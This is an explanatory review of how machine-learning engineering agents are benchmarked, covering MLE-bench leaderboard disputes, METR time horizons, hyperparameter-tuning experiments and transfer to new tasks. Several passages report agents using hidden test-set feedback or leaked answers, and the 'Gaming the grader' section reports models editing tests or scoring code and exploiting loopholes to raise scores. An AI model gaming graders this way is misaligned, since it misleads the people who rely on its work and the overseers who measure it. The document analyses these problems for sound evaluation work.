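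Orze, a rival team, called Disarray "disqualified for test-set feedback". Orze had reported the same medal rate as Disarray on the low-complexity contests, 90.91%, or 20 medals out of 22. It said its agent chose submissions by internal validation alone. If so, an agent can reach that score on these contests without test-set feedback, but this rests on Orze's own account.

A critic then examined the published code and reports behind the other entries and alleged that two more agents had used test results. The first was Famou-Agent, whose public code included an example that ranked candidate programs by this formula:

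fitness = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) + medal bonus

Here, s is the score on the hidden test, with its sign reversed if lower scores are better. The bonus is 1 for bronze, 2 for silver, 3 for gold and 0 for no medal. Since the first term is always between 0 and 1, any program that won a medal would rank above every program that didn't, and the search would then build on the medal winners. The critic found no other way of scoring MLE-bench programs in that code.

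Famou-Agent's developers had said that their agent used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set". Both accounts could be true if the example was not the program behind the leaderboard runs. According to the critic, the developers emptied the public repository in March 2026 without publishing code that supported their statement, although older copies remained available. None of this proves that the leaderboard runs used hidden grades.

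The second case was KAPSO, from the company Leeroo. Its harness graded each valid submission on the hidden test and stopped as soon as one won a medal. Leeroo's researchers disclosed this rule in their paper, so the only dispute is whether it is fair. Under the rule, the hidden grade determines which file ends the run, and the earlier estimate for AIRA-dojo suggests that choosing files by hidden scores can add 9 to 13 points.

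The table lists the leading entries and KAPSO as they stood in March 2026.

| Agent | Medal rate | Evidence on test-set feedback | Listed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.8% | Acknowledged by its developers | Separate table |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | 64.4% | Alleged from example code, denied by its developers | Main table |
| AIBuildAI | 63.1% | No full code or paper to check | Main table |
| CAIR MARS+ | 62.7% | None described in its paper | Main table |
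| LoongFlow | 62.7% | Test scores reportedly guided the search | Separate table |
| MLEvolve | 61.3% | None found in its code | Main table |
| KAPSO | 50.7% | Disclosed in its paper | Main table |

Removing Disarray lowers the top score from 77.8% to 64.4%. Removing every accused entry as well lowers it only to 63.1%, or to 61.3% if only agents whose code has been checked are counted. Test-set feedback may have raised particular scores a lot, but it can't explain most of the rise from 17% in 2024. This check doesn't cover the scores above 70% that developers reported later in 2026.

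The critic also checked how many of the 28 entries in the main table could be verified. Fifteen had a complete public implementation, eight had a partial one, and five had neither public code nor a report. Developers could lose their place for disclosing test-set feedback but keep it if they published nothing, which is a bad incentive whether or not the allegation about Famou-Agent is right. The critic proposed returning to a single table, with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback. The columns are a good idea, but scores obtained using hidden grades still shouldn't be ranked with the others.

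### Answers left in the task files

Agents can also find answers without help from their developers. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired three MLE-bench tasks whose public files revealed the test answers. In the kidney-tissue contest, the test folder contained the outlines the agent was supposed to draw. The smartphone-location contest included the log of the high-precision receiver that had supplied the true positions. In the gesture-recognition contest, the test archive still contained its labels.

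A fourth task has the same kind of fault. The goal is to predict whether people who requested a free pizza on an internet forum received one, and one field in the data names the giver, if known. An agent that feeds every field into a model could get a perfect score without meaning to cheat. A careful engineer would remove that field, because nobody can know the giver before the gift, and could score lower than a less careful one as a result.

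The leaked files affect only four tasks, which limits how far they can raise the overall score. If an agent won 158 medals in 225 runs (70.2%), and all 12 of its runs on those tasks won medals only because of leaked answers, counting them as failures would leave 146 medals (64.9%). Other faults make tasks harder. In a chemistry contest, the preparation code left out the structures of the test molecules, which the original entrants had. The maintainers postponed the repairs to avoid invalidating existing entries, so agents can still exploit the leaks in the original version.

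### Gaming the grader

In June 2025, METR reported that recent models had tried to raise their scores by reward hacking, including on the RE-Bench tasks. Some agents changed the tests or the scoring code, while others found a stored answer that the grader used for comparison or exploited another loophole. Speed tasks are an obvious target because an agent asked to make a program faster could instead change how the grader measures time, which would improve the score without speeding up the program.

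Reviewers who find such a run have to decide how to count it, and the choice can matter more than any difference between models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means the time that a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to results on tasks of many lengths:

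chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

In June 2026, METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The horizon was 11.3 hours when runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours when those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes.

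An example shows why the range can be so wide. Suppose a model makes ten runs on tasks that take a person 30 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. With b set to 1, these runs alone imply the following horizons.

| Runs that cheated | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | 13 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6 | 30 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 | 70 hours |

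With a flatter curve (b = 0.5), the values would range from 5.5 to 163 hours. When success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the success rate moves the halfway point a long way.

The lowest figure, which counts cheating runs as failures, is the most useful to someone who wants to rely on the model's work, because a run that cheats doesn't deliver what they asked for. It may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the cheating runs out assumes that the model would have succeeded in them as often as in the others, which is probably too generous if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. The highest figure counts exploiting a grader as finishing the job, so it shouldn't be used to measure engineering skill. Even the lowest figure can be too high if the reviewers missed some of the cheating.

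### When reuse is ordinary engineering

A defender of these scores could reply that knowing how past contests were won is part of an engineer's skill. Machine-learning engineers routinely look up what worked on similar problems, adapt public code and start from models that others have trained. Their employers care more about whether a method works than whether it is new.

According to the critic's survey, the leaderboard agents MARS+ and KAPSO already search the web for strong models and winning solutions during a run, while MLEvolve and ML-Master 2.0 come with prepared advice on which models to use. Some of this may break MLE-bench's ban on looking up solutions, even though the same research would be sensible at work.

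The reply is convincing when the borrowed knowledge would also help with a problem whose answers nobody has yet. Suppose the online shop's agent remembers a method that won a contest on predicting returns. The agent still has to fit that method to the shop's records, and the shop benefits if the predictions are good. Remembered test labels would not help the shop, and neither would a harness that depends on a hidden grader.

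The reply is weaker when a medal is taken as evidence that an agent matched the human entrants. The entrants could read notebooks shared during the contest, but most of the winners' explanations appeared after it closed. An agent that has learned from those explanations and finishes tenth has shown that it can carry out a good plan, but the people it is ranked against also had to find one.

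## What hyperparameter tuning tests measure

Small tasks make it easier to tell whether an agent remembers a good plan or works one out. In hyperparameter tuning, the data and the model are already in place. The agent only chooses settings such as the learning rate, trains the model, and adjusts the settings based on the result. Researchers can hide the names of the settings, give the agent false results, or prevent it from editing the code, and then measure how much worse it does. They can also compare the agent with automatic tuning methods that use no language model and need very little computation.

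### A search with ten trials

Suppose the engineer at the online shop can train her returns model only ten times, and each training run is called a trial. For each trial, she chooses the learning rate, which controls how far the model's weights move at each step, and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each step. If the learning rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the model has barely improved when time runs out. The best learning rate often depends on the batch size, so she can't safely tune one and then the other. Her first four trials, with invented results, look like this.

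| Trial | Learning rate | Batch size | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 64 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 256 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 32 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.003 | 128 | 22% |

Random search ignores this table and draws the next settings blindly. If a share q of all combinations is good enough, the chance that n random trials include at least one of them is

chance = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If one in ten hyperparameter combinations is good enough, a random search of ten trials has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Random search is the usual baseline, since a method that learns from its trials should beat it.

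Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the trials so far. For every untried combination, the model predicts an error and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. One common rule then tries the combination with the lowest value of

predicted error − κ × uncertainty

The number κ sets how strongly the search favors settings with uncertain results. Suppose the model predicts an error of 18%, give or take 1 point, at a learning rate of 0.006, and 21%, give or take 4 points, at 0.03. With κ = 0.5, the rule picks 0.006, the safer choice. With κ = 2, it picks 0.03, because the error there could be much lower.

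The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a form of Bayesian optimisation that sorts the trials into a good group and a bad one. It estimates which settings are typical of each group, then tries settings that are far more typical of the good one. Here that means learning rates near those of trials 3 and 4. But as Chan and Mora Jimenez point out in *Prior or Feedback?* (2026), the tuning library Optuna by default makes ten random trials before its TPE uses any results. With the engineer's budget, Optuna's TPE would therefore only do random search.

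CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples hyperparameter settings from a normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. After each round of trials, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the better settings, widens or narrows it, and stretches it in directions that have worked. If high learning rates succeed only with large batch sizes, the distribution tilts so that later trials tend to pair the two.

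### Three ways to get a good result

An agent tuning a learning rate might try 0.01 first because many tutorials recommend it. It might instead start with a worse value and reach 0.01 by using the results of earlier trials. Or it might read the training script and find that the model would learn faster with a different design, which changing the learning rate can't provide. The final error doesn't show how much the agent's result depended on recalling settings that usually work, learning from earlier trials, or changing the code or search space, so a test needs a separate control for each ability.

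| Ability | Control |
|---|---|
| Recalling settings that usually work | Grade the first proposal, made before any results, then hide the task description and the names of the settings |
| Learning from the trials so far | Shuffle the scores among the trials, or withhold them, and compare the final results |
| Changing the code or the search space | Give the same model the same budget twice, once with a fixed list of settings and once with the code open to editing |

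Shuffling gives the agent the same settings and scores but assigns the scores to the wrong trials. An agent that does as well with shuffled scores as with correct ones has gained nothing from the results. If it does worse, the drop may overstate the value of the feedback, because false scores can also mislead the agent. Withholding the scores measures that value better.

### How far recall goes

Researchers have worried about memorization since they first used language models for tuning. Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*, introduced LLAMBO, which uses GPT-3.5 to propose settings and predict how well they will do. They tested it on 50 tasks with 25 trials each. Half of the tasks used public datasets, and the other half used three private and two synthetic datasets that could not have been in GPT-3.5's training data. LLAMBO did better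 on average than four standard tuners on both halves, so memorization of particular datasets can't explain its lead.

LLAMBO could still use general knowledge on those private datasets. A sensible depth for a decision tree, for example, is much the same whether the data are public or private. When Liu and colleagues left out the task description and renamed the settings X1, X2 and so on, LLAMBO's predictions got worse. Its lead was also largest early in the search, when it had few results to learn from and general knowledge mattered most.

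Chan and Mora Jimenez had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model, choose 12 settings for adapting a neural network that predicts how waves and fluids change over time. With 20 trials, the model's choice had a lower error on held-out data than random search in all 36 comparisons and than TPE in 35. But its typical first proposal, made before it received any scores, already beat 91.7% of the random configurations on the validation data.

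Most of this knowledge seems to be generic. When the researchers swapped the description of one physical equation for another, the typical first learning rate doubled from 0.0005 to 0.001, but the rest of the proposal hardly changed. With no description, the typical rate was 0.0005, the same as with the original description. The model evidently had a good standard recipe, which it adjusted slightly to the problem. According to Chan and Mora Jimenez, a 2026 study of tabular data by Rodrigues and others traced a language model's early lead to a default configuration rather than to the model.

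Knowing a good standard recipe is useful to an engineer. The recipe is also easy to write down, and a tuner without a language model can then start from it too.

### Do agents use the results?

The best-known evidence that they don't is a shuffling experiment in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025). An agent had to find genes that strongly affect a cell when switched off. In each of five rounds, it chose 128 genes from more than 18,000 and then learned which were hits. In the control condition, the researchers attached the measurements and hit labels to the wrong genes. The table averages the results over five datasets.

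| Model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |

Choosing genes at random gives 30.3 hits, so Qwen was no better than chance in either condition. Claude did much better than chance but equally well with false results, which suggests that it relied on prior knowledge of genes. The data did contain useful information, since a simple statistical method, linear UCB, averaged 84 hits on it. Part of that method's lead may come from the numerical gene descriptions it used.

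This is good evidence about those models on that task, but it transfers poorly to tuning. Learning from results should be easier in tuning, because the error at a learning rate of 0.01 is a strong hint about the error at 0.02, whereas a result for one gene may reveal little about another gene with an unrelated name. Gupta and colleagues also studied chemistry, but they used those tasks to compare search methods and reported the shuffling control only for genes.

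Newer models have also done better on genes. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), removing the hit labels lowered the performance of every language model tested. The paper cites Wainrib and others, who found that sufficiently capable models benefit substantially from feedback.

Chan and Mora Jimenez shuffled the scores that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had seen and asked for its next tuning proposal. It changed one training setting, the number of steps the network predicts ahead, in 49.6% of proposals, compared with 14.4% when they repeated the original request. Rewriting the same scores in scientific notation had no such effect, so its proposals clearly depended on the scores' values. The researchers replayed single decisions and didn't continue the search, so the experiment can't show whether using the scores led to better settings.

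A test can measure learning with little help from recall by hiding what the model is tuning. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave language models 50 trials to find the lowest point of unnamed mathematical functions, so there was no standard recipe to remember. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro found a lower point than CMA-ES.

| Type of function | Language model better | CMA-ES better |
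|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, many low points | 89 | 11 |
| Two inputs, from physical systems | 40 | 60 |
| Two inputs, standard test set | 26 | 22 |
| Five inputs, standard test set | 16 | 32 |

The model could hardly have won 89 of 100 in the first row without using its results, but it used them narrowly. In a separate test, Redko and colleagues showed models ten random trials and asked for more, and the next proposal was always closer to the best trial so far than to any other. Searching this way works when good configurations are almost everywhere, but fails when the best one is isolated or when there are more hyperparameters to vary.

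Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, found a similar split using an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 30 evaluations. Standard Bayesian optimisation did better on an unnamed function, while a version that divided the work between two copies of the language model was competitive on a tuning task. This would make sense if part of the model's success at tuning comes from recall, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

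On a task closer to engineering, repeated feedback helped Claude Opus 5, a current model, on one version of the test but not on another. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), Opus revised how a small model learns to rank protein variants as new laboratory results arrived. When the data were divided one way, revising in every round gave a rank-correlation score of 0.590, compared with 0.600 for a single call to Opus and 0.603 for no edits. When the test covered parts of the protein absent from the training data, revising in every round scored 0.060 higher than no edits.

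### Five trials in a research repository

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test whether agents can use experimental results to choose better settings. Its 30 tasks come from public machine-learning repositories in seven categories: language, vision, time series, graphs, reinforcement learning, large language models and structured learning. Each task starts with one trial of a baseline configuration. The agent then changes the configuration five times, and before each change it sees all earlier settings, scores and logs. It can change only the hyperparameters on a fixed list, not the data or the code. In the main experiment, each trial gets about a tenth of the original training budget.

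Huai and colleagues normalise each task's score so that the baseline is 0 and the result reported in the original paper or repository is 1. They limit each score to between −1 and 1 and average over the 30 tasks. They tested 12 agents and three classical methods, including BOHB, which combines a method like TPE with a rule for stopping poor trials early. Selected results follow, with the share of tasks on which the final trial beat the baseline.

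| Method | Mean score | Beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60.0% |
| BOHB variant | 0.018 | 45.6% |
| Random search | −0.034 | 48.9% |
| TPE | −0.113 | 40.0% |

The agents' lead over the classical methods is partly a product of the scoring. The grade comes from the fifth trial, even if an earlier one was better. An agent can return to its best settings for that last trial, but random search always ends with another random draw. In practice, anyone using random search would keep its best trial. If the benchmark had scored the best of the five trials, and each draw had the same 48.9% chance of beating the baseline on every task, random search would have beaten it in 97% of tasks. The real figure would be lower because some tasks are harder than others, but still well above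 48.9%. The agents would also have gained from this rule, so the size of their lead under it is unknown.

Five trials are also very few for a method that starts with no knowledge. At Optuna's default setting, TPE would choose all five at random. Agents had the further advantage of reading the task description and logs, whereas the classical methods received only settings and scores.

The agents progressed unevenly over the five trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B made most of their gains in the first two, while GPT-5.5 improved more gradually. Kimi-2.6 fell back at the fourth trial and then recovered, Phi-4-14B lost part of an early gain before its last trial, and two of the smaller models stayed near the baseline throughout. Only Sonnet and GPT-5.5 ended with their highest average score. On the two graph tasks, three agents scored −1, which means their final settings were at least as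 far below the baseline as the reported result was above it. An engineer with a record of the baseline would have gone back to it.

Giving trials the full training budget raised Sonnet's mean score to 0.472, but Sonnet still beat the baseline in only 76.7% of tasks. The commercial models ran only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

A separate test with Qwen3-32B roughly separates recall from learning. Qwen's mean score was 0.148 when it could see the results of its own trials and 0.052 when it could see only the baseline result. Random search scored −0.034, so about half of Qwen's advantage over random search remained without feedback from its trials. Its average score was higher with feedback in all seven categories. The test covers only one mid-sized model, and the split might differ for the stronger agents.

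### Fixed settings and open code

A tuning test with five trials favours methods that start with a good guess. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave each method a full day, enough for about 300 trials or more. They also tested an agent that could rewrite the training code.

The testbed was autoresearch, a public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In it, an agent edits the training script of a small language model with about 50 million parameters. Each trial trains the model for five minutes on one GPU. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and lower is better. Karpathy's starting configuration scores about 0.991.

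For the fixed search space, a program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the script, among them the model's depth, two batch sizes and several learning rates. The researchers set the allowed ranges by hand. Nine methods competed:

- four classical ones, namely random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimisation that predicts results with decision trees
- two versions of LLAMBO
- an agent that proposes values for the 14 settings
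- an agent that edits the script freely
- Centaur, a new hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model

Each method had 24 hours of training time, excluding language model response time, and ran three times from different random starts. The main experiments used Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters. The ± figures below are standard deviations across the three runs, and the last column gives the share of trials that crashed because the model didn't fit in memory.

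| Method | Language model | Bits per byte | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
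| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, original design | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent with 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Within the fixed space, TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES clearly beat the methods that relied on a language model alone. The agent with 14 settings did worse than random search. It made tiny changes and stayed close to the starting configuration, so it avoided running out of memory but didn't find anything better. By contrast, 48% of trials crashed under LLAMBO's original design, not far below random search's 56%, even though the method had access to every earlier crash. TPE and CMA-ES learned which settings were too large. The Optuna version of LLAMBO withholds failed trials from the part of the method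 that predicts results, and it crashed even more often than the original.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods beat language-model agents in a fixed space. Their evidence supports this for small and inexpensive models. They turned off Qwen's extended reasoning, and they didn't test Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro alone in the fixed space, so a current frontier model might do much better there.

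The same Qwen model improved its result from 0.9904 to 0.9814 when it could edit the code. This is the comparison the third control calls for, but it is imperfect because the code-editing agent also saw the script and could write much longer replies. Model size mattered for code editing. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen barely improved on the starting configuration, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's edits failed in 87–94% of trials. The small and large Qwen models did about equally well in the fixed space, where they only chose 14 numbers, so code editing was better at separating stronger models from weaker ones.

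Ferreira and colleagues also write that Opus 4.6 still falls short of TPE when it edits code, but the gap is 0.0002. With three runs each, the standard error of that gap is about 0.0019, nearly ten times as large, so the result is best read as a tie. A tie is still a modest result for an agent that could change the whole script, since TPE could only adjust 14 numbers in it. We also can't tell from the final scores how much the agent gained from new code and how much from changing ordinary settings in the file.

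Combining the two approaches gave the best results. In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes every configuration, but on 30% of trials the language model receives that proposal, the current state of the search and the recent results, and may replace the proposal with its own. On one such trial, Qwen changed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware better, and chose a pattern that uses less memory. CMA-ES starts its search without this information about hardware and memory.

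Giving the language model more control helped only up to a point. When Qwen3.5-27B made 50% of the choices, the score improved slightly, from 0.9763 to 0.9746 (lower is better), but at 80% it worsened to 0.9902, almost back to the starting configuration's score. In the one run that the researchers break down, at the usual 30%, the language model's choices weren't especially productive, making up 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements. Centaur's lead over plain CMA-ES may come from a few well-informed suggestions that CMA-ES then refined. That would fit the idea that the language model supplies recalled knowledge and the classical method does the learning.

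### What a high tuning score supports

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Language models beat classical tuners with 5 or 20 trials, but with a day's worth of trials, the classical tuners matched or beat them. The models and tasks also differed, so the number of trials may not fully explain the difference. Still, we would expect this pattern if language models start with better guesses and classical tuners make better use of a long series of results.

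A high score after a few trials is therefore good evidence that an agent can set up a familiar kind of model quickly, a skill that saves a company money when each training run takes days. It isn't evidence that the agent can diagnose an unfamiliar problem from experiments, unless a control shows that the agent needed the trial results to reach its score. It is even weaker evidence of skill in the rest of machine-learning engineering, since someone else has already framed the problem, prepared the data, written the code and listed the settings worth changing.

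Beating default settings is weak evidence of skill, because defaults have to work tolerably on many problems and machines, and nobody has tuned them for the particular test. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, random search, which uses neither knowledge of language models nor the results of its earlier trials, beat Karpathy's starting configuration and achieved about a quarter of TPE's improvement. In AgentHPOBench, a single random draw beat the baseline about half the time.

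A human guess is also a weak baseline, because it is a single attempt compared with the best of many. If an expert's guess is better than 90% of random settings, then by the formula for random search, the best of ten random trials will beat it 65% of the time, the best of 20 will beat it 88% of the time, and the best of 50 almost always will. A fair comparison would give the expert the same number of trials.

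The comparison can also be unfair in the other direction. *Optuna vs Code Llama* (Kochnev, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on thousands of past tuning results to choose the learning rate, batch size and momentum without running any trials. Its single guess had an average error of 0.533, compared with 0.589 across all of Optuna's trials. But an Optuna user keeps only the best trial for each model, and those averaged 0.416. The guess took much less computing than Optuna's search but was worse than Optuna's best settings.

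A tuning test that could show skill would need several things that few of these experiments combine:

- **Strong comparisons.** Random search, TPE and CMA-ES should start from the same default as the agent and get the same number of trials, at several budgets. Every method should submit the configuration it judges best, for grading on data it hasn't used.
- **A separate grade for the first proposal.** The difference between the first proposal and the final one shows how much the search added.
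- **Complete searches with shuffled or missing results.** Changing the next proposal isn't enough. The final configuration has to be better when the results are true.
- **Problems on which the usual recipe fails.** A tester could secretly multiply the learning rate by 100 inside the code. An agent that recalls 0.01 would then do badly at first, and an agent that learns from its trials would find the new optimum.
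- **A second search over the agent's edited code.** If TPE, applied to the original script, reaches the same score, the edits added nothing that tuning couldn't. If the edited script stays ahead after TPE has tuned both versions, the agent improved the program itself.

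## Whether results on a few tasks carry over to new ones

AgentHPOBench has 30 tuning tasks, and Ferreira and colleagues tuned a single training script. People use such results to predict how an agent will do on new problems. The prediction can fail because the tested tasks happened to suit the agent, which statistics can partly account for. It can also fail because the new problem differs from the tested ones in a way that affects performance, which only experiments can reveal.

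### Why more runs don't help enough

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks, r times each. The standard error of its average score is

standard error = √(T² / n + R² / (n × r))

T is the standard deviation of the agent's true success rate across tasks, and R is the standard deviation of its results across runs on one task. Extra runs raise r, which shrinks only the second term. Running the iceberg task a hundred times would give a precise estimate of the agent's success rate on that task, but wouldn't show how well it would do on the taxi fare task.

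Take an agent that wins medals half the time, with T at 40 percentage points and R at 30.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 18.9 |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 15.5 |
| 7 | unlimited | unlimited | 15.1 |
| 70 | 1 | 70 | 6.0 |

Published results can rest on as few as seven tasks. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that coordinates several sessions of the coding agent Claude Code on seven MLE-bench competitions, with one run at each. It won medals in six (85.7%), while the best rivals on the public leaderboard won medals in five.

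An exact 95% interval for six out of seven contains every true medal rate p that makes the result reasonably likely. At the lower limit, an agent would win six or more medals only 2.5% of the time:

7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷ = 0.025, so p = 0.42

At the upper limit, it would win six or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁷ = 0.025, so p = 0.996

The true medal rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 99.6%. For a rival with five medals, one fewer, it could be from 29% to 96%.

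Xin and colleagues also chose the seven competitions by difficulty rather than at random. They sorted the 22 low-complexity competitions by how often earlier agents had won medals in them, then took two easy, two medium and three hard ones. Earlier agents' medal rates ranged from 57% on detecting cancer in tissue images to 0.4% on identifying dog breeds and Tabular May 2022, with an average of 24%. The selection wasn't limited to easy competitions, but because it wasn't random, the 85.7% score on these seven doesn't estimate the score on all 22. The agents also saw official scores from a hidden evaluator while they worked. If that evaluator used the MLE-bench test answers, the agents were getting feedback from the test set.

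A larger benchmark has a smaller version of the same problem. The MLE-bench leaderboard gave Disarray's medal rate as 77.78 ± 0.44. These figures match three passes through the 75 competitions with 58, 58 and 59 medals, and 0.44 is the standard error of their mean. It shows how much the average would move if Disarray repeated the same competitions. For 75 new competitions of the same sort, the error from the choice of tasks is about

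√(0.7778 × 0.2222 / 75) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

That is eleven times the published margin, and it gives a 95% interval of roughly 68% to 87%. (Disarray's use of leaked test information is a separate problem that neither margin covers.)

Comparing two agents on the same tasks can be more precise, because a hard competition lowers both scores. Only the competitions where their results differ affect the gap between them. Suppose two agents get the same result in 66 of the 75 competitions. Of the other nine, one agent wins a medal in seven and its rival in two. The first agent leads by five medals, or 6.7 percentage points, but nine fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time.

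The intervals for EurekAgent and Disarray assume that the tasks are a random sample of the problems a user cares about, but Chan and colleagues kept only competitions with clear descriptions and self-contained data. No interval can account for how agents would do on the competitions they excluded. Tasks can also resemble one another, and 75 similar tasks provide less information than 75 unrelated ones. If the 75 fell into 15 equal groups, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.2, Disarray's margin of error would grow from 4.8 to 6.4 points.

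### How new a new task is

An agent's skill can transfer, or carry over, to problems that differ slightly or greatly from the old ones. The online shop's returns model could face small or large changes of this kind.

| What is new | At the online shop |
|---|---|
| The examples | Next month's orders |
| The dataset | Returns at another shop, with different records |
| The kind of problem | Spotting counterfeit shoes in photographs |
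| The scale | A model trained on a thousand times as many orders |

MLE-bench grades every submission on new examples. Pinchuk's recent competitions tested new datasets. The medical-imaging challenges in ReX-MLE, where most submissions failed badly, came closer to testing a new kind of problem. Testing at larger scales is expensive, so benchmarks seldom do it.

An agent's skill may carry over to new tasks even when the things it builds don't. For example, it could build a good model for every shop, even if each model works only in the shop it was built for. Such a model is good enough for a Kaggle competition or a single customer. But someone who asks an agent for a better training method wants the method itself to work elsewhere.

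### Datasets invented for the test

*WeirdML* is a set of 17 small tasks with unusual data. It describes six of them and gives little more than the names of the rest, so solutions are hard to find online. In one task, a program gets 512 points in a plane, some of which form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star among random noise. Models have practically solved the easy version, where the shape always has the same size and place, so a program can learn which positions go with which shape. In the hard version, the shape can have any size, place or rotation, so that approach fails. Most models did little better than chance on the hard version, though the best result was almost 90%.

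In the regular test, a model writes a complete program, which has 120 seconds to train and make predictions on an old GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory. The model can submit five versions, and after each of the first four it receives the program's output and its accuracy on the test set. Only the best version counts. The test's design therefore lets feedback from the test set influence the score, and the published error bars cover only differences between runs.

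*Agentic WeirdML* let two models, both of which now have successors, explore the data and train on a GPU before submitting anything. GPT-5.5 scored 88.3%, up from 84.9% in the regular test, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.9%, up from 76.4%. Taking the best result any model has achieved on each task gives 92.3%. The two agents rarely set new records on single tasks, but they came near the record on most of them. In a chart on the *WeirdML* site, apparently from mid-2025, the highest score is 55%.

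Both agents also got around the 120-second limit. They trained a model beforehand, converted its weights into a long string of text and pasted the string into the program they submitted, which then only had to make predictions. Opus did this on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. The rules allowed it, and the result beat the best known score in only one case, so it probably explains little of the gain.

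These results are good evidence that the skill of building models carries over to unfamiliar datasets, but the problems are more familiar than they look. Two tasks on reassembling cut-up pictures use images from standard public collections, and a fairly standard method works on a task that involves reading handwritten digits with only 26 labelled examples. There are also no human scores for comparison, so an accuracy of 88% could be better or worse than an engineer would manage.

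### Training on some tasks and testing on others

Another way to study transfer is to train a model on one group of tasks and see whether it improves on another. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the choices that earned high rewards. Training on real competitions is slow because a program took 196 seconds on average to run, so they had language models turn 60 MLE-bench tasks into 848 invented ones with about 50 to 200 examples each. Programs for these tasks ran in 14 seconds on average. For example, a task about naming animals in photographs became one about grading road damage in 147 blurred images.

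They then tested the trained models on the 22 low-complexity MLE-bench competitions, none of which had supplied a training task. The table shows the number of medals. ReAct is a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and it is the only one of the three harnesses they used in training.

| Model size | Harness | Medals before training | Medals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
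| 8 billion | ReAct | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion | ReAct | 3 | 6 |
| 14 billion | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| 30 billion | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| 14 billion | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| 30 billion | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues report a 66.9% relative improvement for the 8-billion-parameter model, but this amounts to two medals and could easily be luck. The medal count rising in six of the seven rows and falling in none is more convincing, although all seven rows use the same 22 competitions. The ReAct instructions tell the agent to grade its file with a scoring tool and keep refining it until satisfied. If the tool used the hidden test answers in the final evaluation too, some of the gain may come from learning to use the grader.

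On 62 further Kaggle competitions, scored by leaderboard position, training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 29.1 to 38.6 with one harness and from 26.0 to 28.7 with another. Training the model instead to copy Claude Sonnet 4.5's work on the 60 original tasks carried over much worse. With the first harness, the share of competitions in which it produced a valid file fell from 71.0% to 17.7%. The model seems to have learned to work in the harness that produced the examples.

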